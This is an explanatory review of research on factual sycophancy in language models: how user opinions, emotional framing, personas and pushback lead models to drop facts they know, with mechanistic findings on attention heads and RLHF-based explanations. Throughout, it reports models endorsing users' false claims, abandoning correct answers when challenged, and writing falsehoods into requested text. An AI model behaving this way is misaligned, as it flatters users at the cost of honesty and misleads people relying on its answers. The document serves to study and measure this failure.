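# How conversational context stops a language model from using what it knows

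## What it means for a model to know a fact and not use it

Large language models learn many facts about the world by learning to predict text. A model can usually state one of these facts when a user asks for it directly. It does so less reliably when the question comes up in a conversation where the user has given their own opinion or shared sad news, or where the model has been told to play a character or is partway through a routine task.

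*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) opens with the example of a model that says the Earth goes round the Sun when asked the question on its own, but asserts the opposite when told to speak as Aristotle. The example is slightly unfair, since a user who asks for Aristotle presumably wants Aristotle's astronomy.

*Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more troubling pair of responses from DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Asked to describe the features of Tesla's Model S when it first launched in 2008, the model pointed out that the car reached customers in 2012. The researchers then put the same sentence into a longer request from someone writing a literature review, who wanted formal academic prose and nothing beyond the outline. This time the model wrote about the car's 2008 debut without correcting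 the date, although nobody had asked it to pretend the date was right.

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) gives an example in which a user who feels down about everything suggests that the Earth is flat. One model corrects the user, while a copy retrained to sound warmer agrees, so the example illustrates an effect of retraining. To show that a model has a fact and fails to use it, researchers have to ask the same model the same question in two settings. The neutral setting has no opinion, emotion, persona or earlier conversation attached. The framed setting adds one of these elements and leaves the facts unchanged.

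### When a model counts as knowing a fact

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its trained weights (the numbers, or parameters, that training adjusts) without finding it in the prompt. Nobody can look up a fact in the weights as in a dictionary, so in practice the definition has to be a test. One right answer is a poor test because a model draws each token (a word or piece of a word) from a set of probabilities, and the same prompt can yield a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next.

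*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule. The model answers each question eight times and passes if more than half of its gradable answers are correct. To count as knowing a fact, it must pass all four questions about that fact: two wordings in the original direction (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?). A study of suppression can drop the reverse questions, because it asks for the same thing in both settings. It can then count a model as knowing a fact if, in the neutral setting, the model answers correctly across rewordings and on most repeated samples.

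Repeating the question helps rule out lucky guesses. A model that doesn't know the answer to a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, but it gets five or more out of eight right only about 3% of the time if its guesses are independent. They may not be, since a model can favour one letter, which is a reason to shuffle the options too.

Rewording a question matters at least as much. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models several wordings of each question after checking that the meaning had not changed. Up to 47% of the question sets drew conflicting verdicts, even with deterministic decoding, which removes random variation by always taking the most probable token. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 statistical tests, but the two results are probably compatible. Calderon and colleagues compared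 the overall distribution of scores under two styles of wording, and that distribution can stay the same while individual questions flip in both directions.

*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) uses a more generous definition. It counts a fact as known if at least one reasonable wording succeeds, and treats the average over wordings as a measure of robustness. That definition suits the question of what training put into the weights. It is the wrong standard for suppression, because a model that finds a fact under only one wording in six will probably miss it in a framed setting too, for reasons unrelated to the frame. The strict standard also has a drawback, since it discards the facts a model produces less reliably, and those may be the ones a frame suppresses most easily.

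Grading can also distort the result. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* that strict grading rejects many correct answers because they are worded differently from the expected ones. When they restricted models to one standard form for each answer, Llama-3.1-70B's score rose from 32.3% to 46.0%. A model that is playing a character or consoling somebody is likely to phrase a correct answer unusually, so strict grading could make it look as if the model failed to use a fact that it did use.

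### Having a fact and applying it

A model can pass a knowledge check on a fact and still fail to use it. In *To Know or Not To Know?*, Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) tested this with 49 names that have two readings, such as Apple the fruit and Apple the company. They first confirmed that six models of the time could talk sensibly about both readings, then asked for a property that fits only one, such as a founding year. Without a hint, the models chose the right reading 80% of the time on average, and 74.5% of the time when it was the less usual one. When the prompt asked for Boeing's date of birth, no model interpreted Boeing as a person. GPT-3.5 denied that Walt Disney was born on December 5, 1901, then gave that same date as the correct one. Those models are long out of date, but work on framing still relies on checking separately whether a model knows a fact and whether it applies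 it.

A model can also fail to use a fact it knows when no frame is present. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in at least one context close to the original source, such as the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts, yet they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of the facts when they answered without reasoning first.

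*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's knowledge of a question as the share of pairs, each made of one correct and one plausible wrong answer, in which the correct answer scores higher. The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a simple classifier applied to its internal activity. Across three open-weight models, measured knowledge was on average 40% higher in relative terms with the classifier than with output probabilities. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

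Such hidden knowledge does not count as suppression, because the term covers only facts that the model has been shown to give in the neutral setting.

### The suppression rate

The suppression rate is a conditional probability:

P(wrong in the framed setting, given right in the neutral setting)

Suppose a test has 100 questions.

- In the neutral setting, the model gets 70 right.
- In the framed setting, it misses 14 of those 70 and gets 14 of the other 30 right.
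- Accuracy is 70% both times, and the suppression rate is 14/70, or 20%.

Average accuracy can hide a frame's effect when gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Faghih and colleagues report that Qwen-3 1.7B, a small open-weight model, scored 16.9% on the TruthfulQA benchmark both with the original wording and by majority vote across wordings, but the two verdicts differed on 23% of the questions. (A verdict could be correct, incorrect or not attempted, so some of these changes were between a wrong answer and no answer.) Rewording adds no opinion, emotion or role, so it also provides a baseline. We can attribute errors to a frame only if it does more damage than rewording, which is why careful studies use paired tests.

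Suppression rates also depend on how failures are counted. Chen and colleagues tried up to ten framed versions of each false premise and counted the premise as suppressed if any one of them drew full compliance. By this rule, rates ranged from 19% to 90% across eight models. GPT-5.1, near the top of that range, corrected 289 of 300 false premises in isolation but complied fully with at least one framed version of 259 of those 289. If the tries were independent, a 20% chance of compliance on each of ten would produce a rate of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The risk from a single message is therefore lower than the reported rate suggests.

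### Five causes of a changed answer

A model that is right in the neutral setting and wrong in the framed one may never have known the answer. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the other 40. It gets about ten of those guesses right, for a score of about 70. If it guesses again in the framed setting, it will miss seven or eight of those ten, so the measured suppression rate will be about 11% even though the framing suppressed nothing. Researchers can remove most of these cases by sampling repeatedly and rewording the questions in the neutral setting.

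Or the model may know the answer but have missed it by chance in sampling. If it gives a fact on six runs out of eight, it will miss that fact on about one run in four, however the question is framed. The remedy is to sample repeatedly in both settings or decode deterministically in both.

A third possibility is that the prompt contained a good reason to change the answer. In-context updating is the revision of an answer because of information in the prompt, and much of it is desirable. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) judge whether an update is warranted by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is true. If a prompt quotes an apparently reliable reference work that dates the Model S to 2008, a model that moves toward 2008 is wrong but has updated reasonably. If the user merely says "I think it was 2008", the same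 move is factual sycophancy, a shift toward a user's unsupported false claim and away from the answer the model would otherwise give. The difference is one of degree, because a user's word is still weak evidence, and much of the disagreement over sycophancy is about how much weight to give it.

A model that gives false astronomy when playing Aristotle is obeying its persona prompt, an instruction telling it who to be. Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompts of this kind change a model's output with little change in its internal representation of truth. Obedience explains an error only if the role requires it. The role of a small child may require getting the boiling point of water wrong, but obedience cannot explain the same mistake from a model playing a physics expert.

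Suppression in the strict sense occurs only when the model knows the fact but fails to use it, the difference is larger than sampling would produce, the prompt offers no adequate evidence against the fact, and no role requires the error. The raw suppression rate counts every kind of failure, so it overstates strict suppression unless the test's design has ruled out the other causes.

The Tesla request is hard to classify because it included an instruction to stick to the outline, so the missing correction could be seen as obedience. But the instruction did not require a falsehood. The model could have described the car without the date, or written 2012 without comment. Chen and colleagues therefore grade responses four ways: an open correction, a silent fix or omission, a hedged acceptance, and a plain statement of the falsehood as fact. A single "uncorrected" score would not distinguish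 a model that merely fails to volunteer a correction, by omitting the date, from one that asserts something false by writing 2008 into a literature review. The two middle grades are the hardest to tell apart. An automated judge matched the majority human label on 86% of 200 responses, and most of the disagreements were between a silent fix and a hedged acceptance.

### Looking inside the network

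Researchers often cannot tell from behaviour alone which cause is at work, so some examine the model's internal activity, called its activations. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta that appears in many of these studies, has 32 layers. Each layer uses the vectors to compute an update, then adds it to them. The running total at each position is called the residual stream, and the total at the last position determines the next token.

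The model also has to move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, which it does through attention heads. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in every layer, 1,024 in all. If a user's opinion near the start of a prompt affects the answer at the end, some heads must have carried it there, directly or in stages.

A truth probe is a simple classifier that separates true statements from false ones by their activations. Sturgeon and colleagues trained theirs on 800 true and 800 false statements, then scored each new statement from the residual stream at its final token. Probes may track how plausible or coherent a statement is rather than whether it is true. They can also fail when conditions change. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance under chat formatting at layers 24 to 30, though it still ranked true statements above false ones at layer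 56. Even a probe that works shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses information it holds. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) run a model on a plain multiple-choice question, which it answers correctly with (D), helium. When they add a user's opinion in favour of (B), hydrogen, the model switches to hydrogen. They then repeat the second run, but at one chosen layer they overwrite the residual stream at the last position with its value from the plain run. If the answer returns to helium, the vector at that layer was carrying whatever caused the switch. Repeating this for each layer and each head shows where the cause lies.

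Patching also picks up components the model ordinarily uses to choose an answer, so the researchers add a control prompt to the map. This prompt contains no opinion and swaps the letters for helium and hydrogen, which makes (B) the right answer. A head that matters when the user gives an opinion but hardly matters when the letters swap probably carries information about the opinion.

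## How a user's stated opinion displaces the correct answer inside the network

A user's wrong opinion could displace a correct answer in two ways. The network might compute the right answer but give the opinion more weight, or the opinion might redirect the computation so that the network never reaches the right answer. Both produce the same wrong answer, so researchers have to trace the computation through the layers to tell them apart. The most detailed attempt is *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, by Chen and colleagues, which mainly studies Llama-3.1-8B.

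### One question in three versions

The plain prompt contains a four-option question and an instruction to answer it. The deceptive prompt adds a user's opinion, such as "I believe the answer is (B)", where B is wrong. Both prompts end with the first words of the model's own reply, "I believe the answer is (", so the next token has to be a letter. The researchers can then focus on the last position in the prompt and on the logits for the four letters, which are the raw scores the model converts into next-token probabilities.

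The label-swapped prompt is the control and contains no opinion. The correct option and a wrong one swap letters, so that B becomes the right answer. This helps separate the components that normally choose an answer from those that respond to the opinion.

The questions came from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The team took 15 subjects from the sciences, medicine and engineering, and left out mathematics because calculation probably works differently from recall. That gave 2,476 candidates, each of which had to pass four screens:

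- The model gives the right letter under the plain prompt.
- When the correct option and a wrong one exchange letters, the model follows the correct text to its new letter. This must hold for all three wrong options.
- When the two options exchange texts instead, the model again follows the correct text.
- At least one of the three wrong options gets a higher logit than the correct answer once the user endorses it.

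The second and third screens remove questions for which the model has only memorised an answer letter. Of the questions that passed the first three screens, 32.8% also passed the fourth. This suppression rate is generous because it counts a question if any of three wrong opinions flips the answer, and one wrong opinion picked at random would flip fewer. For the internal analysis, the team used the wrong option with the strongest pull, so the results describe how a flip happens on questions that are prone to it.

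### Reading an answer before the last layer

At the end of the network, a fixed matrix converts the final residual-stream vector into logits. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies the same matrix to the vector from an earlier layer, as if the network had stopped there:

probabilities at a layer = softmax(W × Norm(h))

Here h is the residual-stream vector at that layer, Norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies before its output, W is the matrix, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Chen and colleagues kept only the four answer letters, so each letter has a probability of about 0.25 at a layer that holds no readable answer.

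In Llama-3.1-8B (layers 0 to 31), all four letters stay near 0.25 up to layer 16. From layer 17, the correct letter climbs steeply in the plain run, as does the user's wrong letter in the deceptive run. The same change comes after layer 17 in Mistral-7B and after layer 27 in Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers.

The lens detects only information that already has the form of an upcoming token. An opinion could be present in the vector in some other form and affect the answer later without showing up in the lens.

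### Where the opinion begins to matter

To find such hidden influence, the team patched the residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time, from the plain run into the deceptive run and separately into the label-swapped run. They measured how far each patch restored the original answer with the normalized logit difference. Call the logit of the plain run's answer, minus the logit of the answer that replaced it, the gap. Then:

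normalized logit difference = (patched gap − changed gap) / (plain gap − changed gap)

Suppose that in the plain run helium has a logit of 6 and hydrogen a logit of 2, so the plain gap is 4. In the deceptive run helium has 3 and hydrogen 5, so the changed gap is −2. If a patch at an early layer leaves the gap at −1.8, the score is 0.2/6, or about 0.03, and the patch has had almost no effect. If a patch at a later layer brings the gap to 1, the score is 3/6, or 0.5, and helium is ahead again, though by less than in the plain run. A score of 1 means the patch has fully restored the plain gap.

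With the label-swapped prompt, the score stays near zero until layer 17 and then jumps. Before that layer, the last position holds nothing specific to the answer, so overwriting it makes no difference. With the deceptive prompt, the score starts to rise around layer 12, so some information about the opinion reaches the last position, and can change the outcome, several layers before any answer is readable there. Patching much earlier than layer 12 fails because later heads still copy the opinion into that position.

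Chen and colleagues call the first step opinion registration and the second answer retrieval.

### Opinion heads and answer-retrieval heads

The residual stream mixes the output of many components, so the team next patched attention heads individually. In the label-swapped run, the heads with large effects were mostly in layer 17 and later. In the deceptive run, these late heads also had large effects, as did a group several layers earlier. The correlation between a head's effects in the two runs was 0.85 for the late heads and 0.26 for the early ones.

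The early group are the opinion heads, and the late group are the answer-retrieval heads. Classifiers could decode the user's wrong answer from the opinion heads in the deceptive run, but could not reliably decode the correct answer from them in either run. The answer-retrieval heads carry whichever answer the model is about to give, and classifiers could decode the correct answer from them in the plain run and the wrong one in the deceptive run.

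If the opinion heads cause the flip, interfering with them should undo it. The team tested this with patching and ablation. Patching replaces a head's output with its output from the plain run, which removes the effect of the opinion but keeps whatever else the head does. Ablation sets the output to zero, which removes both. Before either intervention, the model agreed with the user on every selected question.

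| Model | Agreement left after patching opinion heads | Most answers recovered by ablating one head | Most plain accuracy lost by ablating one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% (4 heads) | 44 points | 6 points |
| Mistral-7B | 18.6% (10 heads) | 16 points | 4.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23.0% (10 heads) | 17.8 points | 5.3 points |

Four attention heads out of 1,024 account for most of the effect in Llama. In the other two models, more heads carry the opinion, so this concentration in a few heads is partly specific to Llama.

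The researchers then varied the test to see whether the same heads still carried the user's opinion. In one version, the model answered free-form trivia questions with no answer letters to copy. In another, the model first answered correctly, then the user rejected its answer and proposed another. In a third, the user described the wrong option without using any of its words, so heads that only copied repeated words could not have carried the description. Hydrogen, for example, became "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars". Each time, 8 of the 10 strongest early heads in Llama were the same as in the original test.

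These heads seem to carry something closer to a pointer than to an answer. To test this, the team inserted a head's output from one trivia question into an unrelated one. Output from an answer-retrieval head made the first question's wrong answer much more likely in the second. Output from an opinion head had only about a fifth of that effect. A pointer to "the option the user named" would behave like this, because it means little in a prompt where the user named something else.

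Much of this mechanism exists before post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained only to continue text, seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten late ones were the same as in the assistant version. Post-training more than doubled the average effect of the strongest early heads, from 0.051 to 0.116, but left that of the late ones almost unchanged. Both versions were given the wrong claim as a bare "The answer is (B)", because the base model has no consistent representation of a user.

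That caveat may help explain why studies disagree about sycophancy in base models. Some find clear sycophancy and others find hardly any, partly because they measure it differently, according to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026). In *No Matter Who You Are*, Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) identified internal directions connected with recognising that a text has an addressee. Base models could recognise addressees about as well as assistants could, but strengthening or weakening these directions reliably changed sycophancy only in the assistants. Post-training may therefore amplify an existing response to claims and tie it to the presence of a user.

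### Whether the correct answer is overridden or never retrieved

The title of *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a correct answer forms and then loses. The study gave seven models of similar size MMLU questions together with a user's wrong opinion, and they agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. (This is not a suppression rate, since it includes questions that the models would have got wrong anyway.)

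Wang and colleagues tracked the model's preference among the four answer options from layer to layer. At each layer, they used the logit lens to get a logit for each option, then rescaled the four logits linearly so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. They called the result a Decision Score. Logits of 2, 5, 3 and 1, for example, would give scores of 0.25, 1, 0.5 and 0. In Llama-3.1-8B, the runs with and without the user's opinion look alike through the first ten layers and separate between about layers 16 and 19, after which the user's answer dominates.

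Wang and colleagues found that, when the user states an opinion, the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer". This agrees with what Chen and colleagues saw, but it is hard to reconcile with the title of Wang and colleagues' paper, because in an override the preference for the correct answer should rise and then fall. Wang and colleagues also reduced the model's agreement with the user by patching at layer 32, the last in their numbering. A patch there carries over an almost finished answer, so it cannot show at what point the correct one was lost.

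Genuine overrides do occur in other settings. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt gave models worked examples with false labels. The middle layers computed the correct label, but heads in late layers then copied the false one.

The evidence suggests that a user's stated opinion makes the model attend to the wrong part of the prompt. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, found something similar when they placed a short persuasive passage before the answer options. In Llama-3, a single attention head in layer 17 had the largest effect. Its output fell into four clusters, one for each option, and successful persuasion moved it abruptly from the correct cluster to the promoted one. The head copies whichever option it attends to. When the researchers restored only its attention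 pattern from the unpersuaded run, the probability of the correct answer rose by 42 percentage points, compared with 47 when they restored its whole output. Most of the head's effect therefore came from attending to the wrong option.

The correct answer could still be available at the position of the correct option, even if it never reaches the end of the prompt. Sun and colleagues could tell the correct option from the promoted one by the vectors at those positions, and a small trained correction to the heads raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 points. But a classifier could tell the two options apart by recognising which one the passage promoted, without any information about which was correct. The result is therefore some evidence that the knowledge survives, but it isn't conclusive.

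Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, make a stronger claim, that a wrong hint can erase the correct answer. They added hints from people with various levels of medical training to exam questions, and trained probes to read the correct letter on runs without hints. On questions that a physician's wrong hint had flipped in Gemma-2-9B, the probes' accuracy fell from above 0.9 to about 0.05. But when a model answers correctly, the correct letter is also the letter it is about to give, so a probe trained on such runs may have learned to read the upcoming answer. Such a probe would score far below the chance level of 0.25 when the upcoming answer was wrong, whether the model had erased the correct answer or never retrieved it.

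Pandey argues the opposite, that models detect the user's error but agree anyway. In twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, Pandey looked for the attention heads whose output differed most between true and false statements, and for those whose output differed most between right and wrong user opinions. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same. These shared heads evidently help keep the model from agreeing with false beliefs, since zeroing them in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%.

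Chen and colleagues object that Pandey's method, which contrasts correct opinions with incorrect ones, probably finds heads that track truth rather than heads that carry the opinion. That seems right, but it doesn't contradict Pandey's main observation, which is that a signal that something is false can form while the user's opinion is in the prompt. This signal could form even if retrieval fails, since a network could register that Sydney is not the capital of Australia without retrieving Canberra. It is less clear that the signal is strong when the model agrees with a wrong opinion, because Pandey's comparison averages over all wrong-opinion prompts, and Gemma-2-2B disagreed with the user on most of them.

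When a user states an opinion and the model answers immediately, then, "redirected" is a better word than "overridden". It also fits the argument in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that models treat a user's claim as information about the answer. The paper bases this argument on weight pruning and tests of source reliability.

### Pushback that proposes no answer

"Are you sure?" doesn't suggest a different answer, and the correct one is already in the conversation because the model has just written it. Chen and colleagues found that this kind of pushback flipped the model's answer on 38.6% of known questions in Llama-3.1-8B, 10.7% in Mistral-7B and only 0.8% in Gemma-2-9B. Gemma flipped too rarely for them to analyse its attention heads.

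In Llama, only 4 of the 10 early heads with the strongest effects under pushback were also among the strongest when the user proposed an answer, and the correlation between the heads' effects in the two cases was 0.27. Mistral's results were similar. Some of the heads that favoured a change of answer under pushback had worked against agreement when the user named an alternative. The team trained classifiers on these heads' output after the pushback and found that several of the heads encoded the original, correct answer.

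The heads that help the model abandon an answer also encode that answer. The researchers propose that suppressing the answer requires encoding it, and that suppressing it leaves room for another. The evidence is indirect, because it combines what the heads encode with what happens when patching removes their contribution. If this explanation is right, "override" fairly describes the effect of pushback, since the model has the correct answer and the heads help suppress it.

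Other experiments confirm that the challenge itself drives the change, but show more overlap between the two kinds of pressure. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) blocked attention to the user's challenge, and to a fixed reply that followed it, within one band of six layers. The rate at which Llama-3.1-8B retracted correct answers fell from 37% to zero, while blocking random bands had no effect. Patching heads that also respond to other misleading cues reversed 44% of the retractions in Llama and 75% in Gemma-2-2B. The two kinds of pressure probably share part of their mechanism, with additional heads involved when the user gives no alternative.

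*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) examined two smaller models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. The attention heads most closely linked to retracting an answer were in the middle layers and attended strongly to the user's expression of doubt. Shifting their activity away from the pattern typical of retraction raised Llama's post-challenge accuracy from 37.2% to 49.3% and hardly changed its first answers. The direction of this shift overlapped little with directions that other researchers had linked to truthfulness, so resisting a challenge may be partly separate from knowing the answer.

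Pushback sometimes helps. When Genadi and colleagues challenged Gemma-3-4B, it abandoned a correct answer on 21% of all questions but corrected a wrong one on 11%, a benefit that a test counting only abandoned answers would miss. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that the balance between abandoned and corrected answers depends on how much the model may write before it answers again. Even an uninformative challenge can lead a model to check its work if it has space to reason.

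### Three proposed modes of agreement

If different kinds of pressure activate different heads, there might also be different kinds of agreement. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) propose three: accommodating someone to keep the peace and preserve warmth, flattering them to win approval, and yielding to avoid conflict. They tested Gemma-2-9B on 948 situations involving social pressure, each with a neutral system prompt and with three personas designed to produce the three kinds of agreement.

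A judge model that read only the responses identified the condition 57.8% of the time, but simple classifiers using the network's activations separated the modes perfectly from layer 14 onward. The modes were furthest apart at layer 18, interventions had their largest effects at layers 22 to 26, and the choice of words settled around layers 32 and 33. The factual tests showed a similar delay between registration and retrieval. The modes relied largely on the same attention heads, and only the warm, accommodating mode had heads of its own.

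The classifier may have separated the modes perfectly just by detecting which instructions the model received, since each persona came with different ones. Jain and colleagues repeated the test without personas, using only the situations to produce the modes, and still got 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. But the situations also differ in wording, and the researchers accept that their classifiers may pick up regularities in the text. The study gives good reason not to treat all agreement as one quantity, but much weaker reason to think that these three modes are the natural divisions. Most of its evidence also comes from a model acting under a persona, where the model could be agreeing because it was following instructions.

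### Larger models and longer answers

The most detailed analyses are of models with 2 to 9 billion parameters answering short factual questions. Chen and colleagues say they have not tested whether their mechanism holds in larger models or extended dialogue. Pandey studied models with up to 72 billion parameters, but testing every head separately took too much computation in those with 32 billion or more. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, zeroing the shared heads no longer had a clear effect, probably because other components could do the same work.

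Sycophancy rates can also differ greatly between versions of one model. Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B share base weights but differ in post-training. Pandey measured sycophancy of 39% in the first and 3.5% in the second, although most of the top heads for judging truth and those for responding to opinions still coincided. Identifying these heads in one model is therefore a poor way to predict how often even a closely related model will defer to a user's opinion.

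Most of these experiments also make the model answer immediately, while many current models write out a chain of reasoning first. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) tested four reasoning models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on school science questions. A question counted as known only if the model answered it correctly in more than half of ten neutral runs. Adding "I think it's X" did not reliably mislead these models, so Duszenko built up pressure over several turns in which the user talked about uncertainty or a personal stake in the subject.

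A sycophantic anchor is a sentence in the reasoning that sharply reduces the chance of a correct final answer. To find anchors, Duszenko had the model complete its reasoning 20 times from just before each sentence and 20 times from just after it:

importance = share correct from before the sentence − share correct from after it

If 16 of 20 completions are correct when they start before a sentence, and 4 of 20 when they start after it, the sentence's importance is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. This is above the threshold for an anchor, which was 0.5.

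In one example, the user mentions that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village, then suggests a wrong answer to a question about the boundaries of tectonic plates. The model at first favours the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, but in its fifth sentence it brings up the village and shifts toward the user's suggestion, tidal waves and sedimentation. The logarithm of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the suggested answer's falls from +5.4 to −2.4. If this is a natural logarithm, the odds went from about 220 to 1 in favour of the correct answer to about 11 to 1 against it. A reasoning model can therefore retrieve the correct answer and then override it in its text, whereas a model that answers quickly might never retrieve it.

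In the model Duszenko examined most closely, anchors were most common 5–15% of the way into the reasoning. But Duszenko reports 1,462 anchors in 509 responses, an average of nearly three per response. The share of correct completions can fall by 50 points at most twice unless it recovers in between. Many responses must therefore have moved back toward the correct answer, which makes it hard to regard each anchor as a commitment.

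Duszenko also tested whether the model was already set to agree with the user before it began reasoning. At the end of the prompt, probes distinguished cases that would lead to sycophantic anchors from those that would lead to correct ones with 55–68% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. At the anchor itself, accuracy was 73–78%. Agreement therefore seems to build up during the reasoning, although in the smallest model the probe already reached 68% before the reasoning began. Duszenko suggests that the model has to suppress the correct answer in order to agree, and that the probes detect traces of this suppression. The experiments did not test this idea by intervening on the activations; they changed only the text of the reasoning.

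## Why models give weight to unsupported claims

Tracing a user's opinion through a network shows how it changes the answer, but not why the network gives it weight. Researchers have proposed two main explanations. The first is that people who rate a model's answers tend to prefer agreement, so training on their ratings teaches the model to agree. The second is that the model treats any claim in the prompt as evidence about the answer, whoever makes it, and gives the user's unsupported claims too much weight.

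Both explanations could be true of the same model, but they suggest different remedies. If biased ratings are the cause, developers could correct the ratings and lose little. If the model agrees with users for the same reason that it accepts corrections from a textbook, then training it to resist users may also make it ignore textbooks.

### Training on human ratings

Post-training usually includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the preference model, learns to predict their choices. Further training then makes the assistant more likely to give answers that the preference model scores highly.

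*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether raters in one of Anthropic's preference datasets favored answers that agreed with the user. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model then predicted the raters' choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%. The raters also favored truthful answers.

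The team also tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. The comparison favored the endorsements because the researchers had picked each one as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

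Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens when training optimises such a reward. In their idealised version, training raises the reward but pays a penalty for moving away from the base model. The result is a simple reweighting:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β measures how strongly training favors responses that earn more reward. Suppose a base model endorses a user's false claim 20% of the time, and every endorsement earns one more point of reward than every correction. With β = 1, the odds of endorsement are multiplied by 2.72, rising from 0.25 to 0.68, so the model endorses the claim 40% of the time. A base model that endorsed the claim only 1% of the time would rise to 2.7%. Firm knowledge therefore gives some protection, although with β = 5 the same model would reach 60%. If corrections earned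 the higher reward, the formula would predict less endorsement after training.

Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But when they used the preference model from that training to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers were less likely to follow a user's wrong belief. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

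### How far a claim should move an answer

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad defend the evidence account. They regard factual sycophancy as excessive in-context updating, and Bayes' rule provides a standard for how much updating is justified.

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.90 and answer B 0.05, with C and D sharing the rest. A is then favored over B by 18 to 1. If a source says the answer is B, how far those odds should shrink depends on how much more likely the source is to name B when B is right than when A is right.

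If the source is right 60% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other three options, it names B 60% of the time when B is right and 13.3% of the time when A is right. Its answer of B is therefore 4.5 times as likely if B is right, which lowers the model's odds for A over B from 18:1 to 4:1. For a source that is right 90% of the time, the two rates are 90% and 3.3%, a ratio of 27, which puts B ahead 3:2. The break-even accuracy is about 86%, so a model this confident should not switch for a user who is right less often than that.

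The result depends heavily on the assumption about errors. If everyone who gets the question wrong picks B, a 90%-accurate source names B 10% of the time when A is right. The ratio then falls to 9, and A is still twice as likely as B. This matters for the experiments below because the researchers deliberately picked the wrong option that another model found most plausible.

Measurements on Llama-3.1-8B give an idea of how much the model overweights a user's claims. When a user asserted a wrong answer, the log-odds of that answer (the logarithm of its odds against all the others) rose by 5.59 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 270. With four options and evenly spread errors, an increase that large would be justified only if the user were right about 99% of the time. This comparison is rough because it treats the model's probabilities as accurate, and they are probably too extreme.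 *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* found that released models typically gave their chosen answer a probability between 0.89 and 1.0, well above their actual accuracy.

### Varying the source and the audience

If models treat claims as evidence, a claim from a more reliable source should influence their answers more. Shapira and colleagues tested this on four recent models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. For each model, they took questions it had answered correctly from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and added one sentence in favour of a wrong option.

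The researchers first varied who made the claim. The user might say "I believe the answer is" followed by the option, or attribute it to a friend, a professor, a textbook or several independent sources. In another version, the model called a lookup tool that returned the wrong answer. The models followed credible sources much more often than they followed the user, and the tool was particularly influential. Most models were swayed nearly as much when the user merely reported that a tool had returned the answer, so they responded mainly to how good the evidence appeared and less to whether it came directly from the tool or through the user. Yet they followed the user more often than a third party without credentials, which suggests that they give a claim some extra weight because the user makes it.

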